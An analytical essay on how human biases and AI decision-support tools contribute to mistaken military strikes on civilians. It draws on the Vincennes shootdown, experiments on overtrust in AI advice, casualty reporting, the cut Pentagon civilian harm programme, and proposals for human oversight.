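A calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that a driver is a bomber, or odds of 1 to 99. For each new observation, the analyst should multiply the odds by how many times as likely it is if the driver is a bomber than if he isn't. A stop at an office is about equally likely either way, so the odds should stay about the same. If the analyst instead doubles the odds after each of ten such observations, they rise to 1,024 to 99, or a 91 percent chance, although the analyst has learned nothing. Longer surveillance can make this worse by supplying more observations to misread.

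Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. It can occur without any earlier belief about the target. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a building because the software wrongly listed it as a target. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. If officers did expect Maven to flag stale data before the Minab strike, they made an error of omission.

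The biases need different remedies. Analysts could record their own judgement before they see the software's, which would make them examine the evidence themselves. That would do little for a team that already shares a wrong belief, because its members would still misread the evidence. The biases can also combine when people take a machine's output as their first belief and interpret everything afterwards to fit it. Crootof warns that adding AI in this way could produce misidentifications "on steroids".

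Kahn and colleagues also distinguish automation bias from following bad orders. If a headquarters tells its staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedure, and training the staff to be sceptical won't correct it.

### Correct data aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the ship fired about seven minutes after take-off.

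Navy investigators examined the tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. The tapes showed the plane climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

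The display made this mistake easier. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read its altitude from a smaller display and compare successive readings. A later explanation is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant military aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the military aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

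Scholars draw opposite lessons from the case. Crootof treats it as an example of automation bias, writing that Aegis gave the airliner a fighter's icon and that the crew deferred to the system despite contradictory data. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output, which would mean the crew trusted the system too little.

The Navy found that Aegis recorded the plane's altitude and code correctly but did not use them to identify it as an airliner. The F-14 identification began with a crew member, who had probably picked up a military signal from another aircraft and attached it to this one. Others aboard may then have trusted the label because it was on the screen. Confirmation bias better describes the main error, since the crew had accurate readings and reported something closer to what they feared.

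### Three experiments with right and wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that tested how people use advice from AI. The survey covered only city dwellers in China and Russia. The other countries were the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

Participants checked an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

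People were more likely to change their answer if they thought the adviser was thoroughly tested. Those who knew the least about AI trusted it slightly too little, those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and those who knew the most were better at judging when to rely on it. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

The task is more like identifying a warplane from aboard a ship than like the judgements behind most of the strikes on civilians. In the easier rounds, participants could find the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide, whereas the analysts in the Kabul strike could not have used a guide to work out what was in Ahmadi's containers.

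In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a task closer to a drone strike. More than 500 people took part in two experiments, one in a laboratory and the other online. They saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a recommendation, and participants could change their minds.

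The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. Participants still reversed their decisions in well over half of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent towards the 50 percent expected from guessing.

This is the most worrying of the three results, but the task encouraged people to defer. Participants had only a fading memory of a symbol and couldn't look at it again, so it was reasonable to listen to what seemed to be another witness. Drone analysts can usually replay the video, but an officer at the end of a long chain may, like the participants, have nothing to look at.

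In the third experiment, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. About half of the advice was correct. In the easier rounds where it was wrong, the figures were about 8 and 18 percent.

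The cadets changed their answer more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was supposedly still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their data give some reason for doubt, because knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they controlled for group. The cadets had volunteered for a little course credit, and may simply have taken a military task more seriously. They were also students, and no commander was waiting for their answers.

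The study reports that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, but these figures probably overstate how much people distrusted the AI. The study appears to count everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, including people who were already right. The cadets "rejected" 229 pieces of correct advice out of only about 258. They had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so in most of these cases they probably already agreed with the AI. Horowitz and Kahn's finding about people with little knowledge of AI is better evidence of excessive distrust, although the effect was small. Such distrust could also endanger civilians, if a crew ignored a correct warning that a building was a clinic.

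None of the three experiments tested a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has accepted 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect that the next recommended target is a school. More accurate software may therefore make fewer wrong recommendations, but people may be less likely to catch those that remain.

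### Doubts, lists and dissent

Before the Uruzgan attack, analysts in Florida reported children and thought the convoy was leaving. The captain who ordered the attack received a weaker version of the report about children and was never told that the convoy seemed to be leaving. Anyone who passes on a doubt can soften it or leave it out. If each of four people relays it intact 80 percent of the time, it reaches the commander intact only 41 percent of the time. A simple safeguard would be to send any report of a child or a possible wrong target directly to the commander, word for word, and require someone to record, before the attack, why it no longer applies.

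In other cases, the information that would have prevented the strike existed but did not reach the people who needed it. The hospital in Kunduz was on the no-strike list, World Central Kitchen had given the Israeli military its plan, and an analyst had noted the change at Minab in a tool that was not connected to the target database. Software could check every set of coordinates against such records and, if it found a conflict, withhold the coordinates from the weapon until someone had explained it. Troops under fire would need a way to override the check, and the software should record each override for investigators. The check would still miss any protected site that was not in the records.

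The inspector general who reviewed the Kabul strike recommended a red team to argue against the prevailing interpretation. Members of a strike cell have good reasons to keep doubts to themselves, because a person who delays an attack on a real bomber may share the blame for what the bomber does. Red team members can object more easily because it is their job. They need the authority to delay an attack. They also need the original video and reports, because they will probably repeat the strike cell's mistakes if they read only its summary. Commanders could test the team by mixing files on known civilians into its work and counting how many it identifies as civilians.

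### How long each target gets

Amnesty International USA cites reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. One person reviewing 2,000 targets in that time without a break would have about 86 seconds for each.

Two countries shared the targets, and their staffs had approved many of them before the war. If 20 reviewers were on duty at all times during those two days, they could have spent 29 minutes on each target. That is long enough to compare a recent satellite image with an old description, but not to find out who lives in a house.

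Adding analysts does not help the commanders who approve their work. If three commanders divided 2,000 approvals among themselves and never slept, they would have a little over four minutes for each. At the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each junior target, one person could get through the whole list in about 11 hours. (Kahn and colleagues consider early reports that officers had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect", and attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that commanders accepted.)

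The time available to check each target also depends on how many targets a commander chooses to attack. A school wrongly listed as part of a naval base would have been just as easy to check on the third day of the war as before it began, and a commander could have waited until then to attack buildings that had not been checked.

### Mistakes that nobody records

An armed force can't learn from a misidentification it doesn't recognise. When staff reject a report of civilian deaths, the strike remains recorded as a success and the reasoning behind it as sound. If engineers later use those records to train or test software, the data will label the dead civilians as fighters.

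ProPublica reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon, found that commanders in the battle for Raqqa, Syria, too often dismissed reports of civilian casualties and too rarely learned from mistaken strikes. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser who worked on no-strike lists, said every command's first reaction was "No, we didn't kill civilians."

Investigators also need to know which software the targeting staff used. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Pentagon, when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a program makes targeting more or less accurate. If 4 percent of strikes planned without a program hit the wrong target and 2 percent of those planned with it did, investigators would need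 reliable findings on about 1,100 strikes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A few famous cases can't replace routine records of which program and version staff used, how old its data were, what it recommended and how long someone spent checking the recommendation.

The Pentagon publishes an annual report on civilian casualties, which Congress has required since 2018. Few other countries publish anything comparable. In the edition released in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two American strikes in Yemen in April 2025 had killed 148 civilians, 80 at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) ranks these tolls among the highest the United States has ever acknowledged for individual strikes.

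In its report, the Pentagon also acknowledged five deaths in a third strike, on a home in Sanaa, which is more than Airwars had first counted. Airwars had referred all three strikes to the military. It documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the seven-week bombing campaign, so the Pentagon acknowledged about two-thirds of those deaths but only a tenth of those incidents. The report left out declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria, and attacks on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs.

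The two large strikes were probably different kinds of failure. US forces meant to hit the port, where most of the dead worked, so the dispute is over whether the port was a lawful target and how many deaths they should have expected. Human Rights Watch called that strike an apparent war crime. The detention centre held African migrants, which makes misidentification more likely, but the death toll does not show what the attackers thought the building was. No public evidence links AI to the choice of either target. Other planners can learn little from the admission without an explanation of both decisions.

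### The civilian harm plan and its cuts

The Pentagon had started to build an organisation to correct these failures. In March 2017, three American strikes in Syria and Iraq killed large numbers of civilians within a week. Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered a review, which the Pentagon released in 2019. Some advocacy groups considered it too narrow. The Kabul strike and the New York Times investigation of the air war against ISIS led Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, to adopt the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* in August 2022.

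The plan called for staff to map where civilians lived and moved before an attack, keep no-strike lists current, investigate reports of harm and use the findings in training. It also called for measures against confirmation bias, and Crootof notes that it included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk. In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to coordinate the work and appointed Michael McNerney, who was lead author on RAND's critical report, to run it.

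By ProPublica's count, the Pentagon assigned around 200 people to the mission, about 30 of them at the centre. The first teams went to Central Command, Africa Command and the Joint Special Operations Command. Bryant said Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of the special operations command, ordered thorough reviews of mistaken strikes and changed procedures as a result.

The programme had weaknesses even before the cuts. ProPublica cites a report by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, which found that the military was still slow to compensate victims and that outsiders struggled to monitor some of the new policies. Critics argued that the laws of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

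Some evidence from Afghanistan counts against the last objection. Crootof cites research showing that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so the research doesn't show that protecting civilians caused the success, but it suggests that missions can protect civilians and still succeed.

Several of President Trump's nominees for senior defence posts endorsed the programme at their confirmation hearings in 2025. But by late February it was collapsing under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted the military to concentrate on "lethality". Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 percent of the mission was gone. Central Command cut its team from ten people to one, then refilled a few of the posts for the war against Iran. The Pentagon can't formally close the centre without congressional approval,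 but Bryant said it no longer had a "mission or mandate or budget".

Former officials believe the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the following year. Some of them had lost their jobs in the cuts, and the programme had run too briefly for anyone to measure its effect. Their argument is strongest for mistakes like the one at Minab, because updating no-strike lists was part of the programme's work. It is weaker for strikes like the one in Kabul, where a specialist would have had only hours to challenge the identification.

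### Would better AI prevent these errors or speed them up?

Supporters of military AI argue that software can relieve people who have too much to watch. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, summarises their view that the software may improve situational awareness and reduce mental strain. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, accepts that there is a serious case for these systems because they process information faster than any human team, but warns that their behaviour is hard to predict in conditions unlike their training data.

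Crootof thinks good design could correct most of the problems AI brings to targeting, if the military used AI only where it was suitable. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently, and that oversimplified or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A program could show how old a record is, warn that a child has entered the camera's view, or present the best evidence that a suspect is a civilian.

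Opponents reply that armed forces buy these systems to attack more targets. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* summarises a joint statement by Amnesty International, Access Now and many other groups. The groups say technical safeguards alone cannot make AI targeting safe in current conditions, and warn that human approval may become a formality if software produces targets too quickly for meaningful review. They want states to stop using AI in targeting and disclose how they already use it, and companies to stop supplying it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that militaries are also bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians. The same software could then influence both the choice of a target and the assessment of civilian harm, which is the main check on attacking it.

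The two sides disagree mainly about what armed forces will do with the time software saves. If a program cuts 30 minutes from the work on each target, staff can spend those minutes checking that target or preparing another. The supporters' designs are plausible, but the opponents have better evidence about current practice, since officials in the United States and Israel have emphasised how many more targets their systems let them produce.

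Witnesses told the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

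That warning applies to a bill three House members introduced in July. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the bill would require meaningful human oversight, or a human decision-maker, for any intentionally lethal strike with an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. This could prevent a drone from choosing a petrol station as a target by itself, but it would not have saved the children at Minab, because people approved that target.

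Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) similarly objects that control cannot be reduced to "who clicks last". It also describes a more useful provision that would require the Pentagon to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. In Kunduz, headquarters staff realised that the gunship was firing on a hospital but never ordered it to stop. A named officer with that duty might have acted. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that lawmakers' efforts to regulate military AI still have important gaps.

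As a further safeguard, Crootof proposes a system for compensating civilians harmed by accidents in war. Victims now often turn to criminal law, where an honest mistake is usually a defence and even a conviction may bring them no money. Under a compensation scheme, they would not have to prove a crime. A military that had to account for each mistake would also have more reason to find out how it happened.
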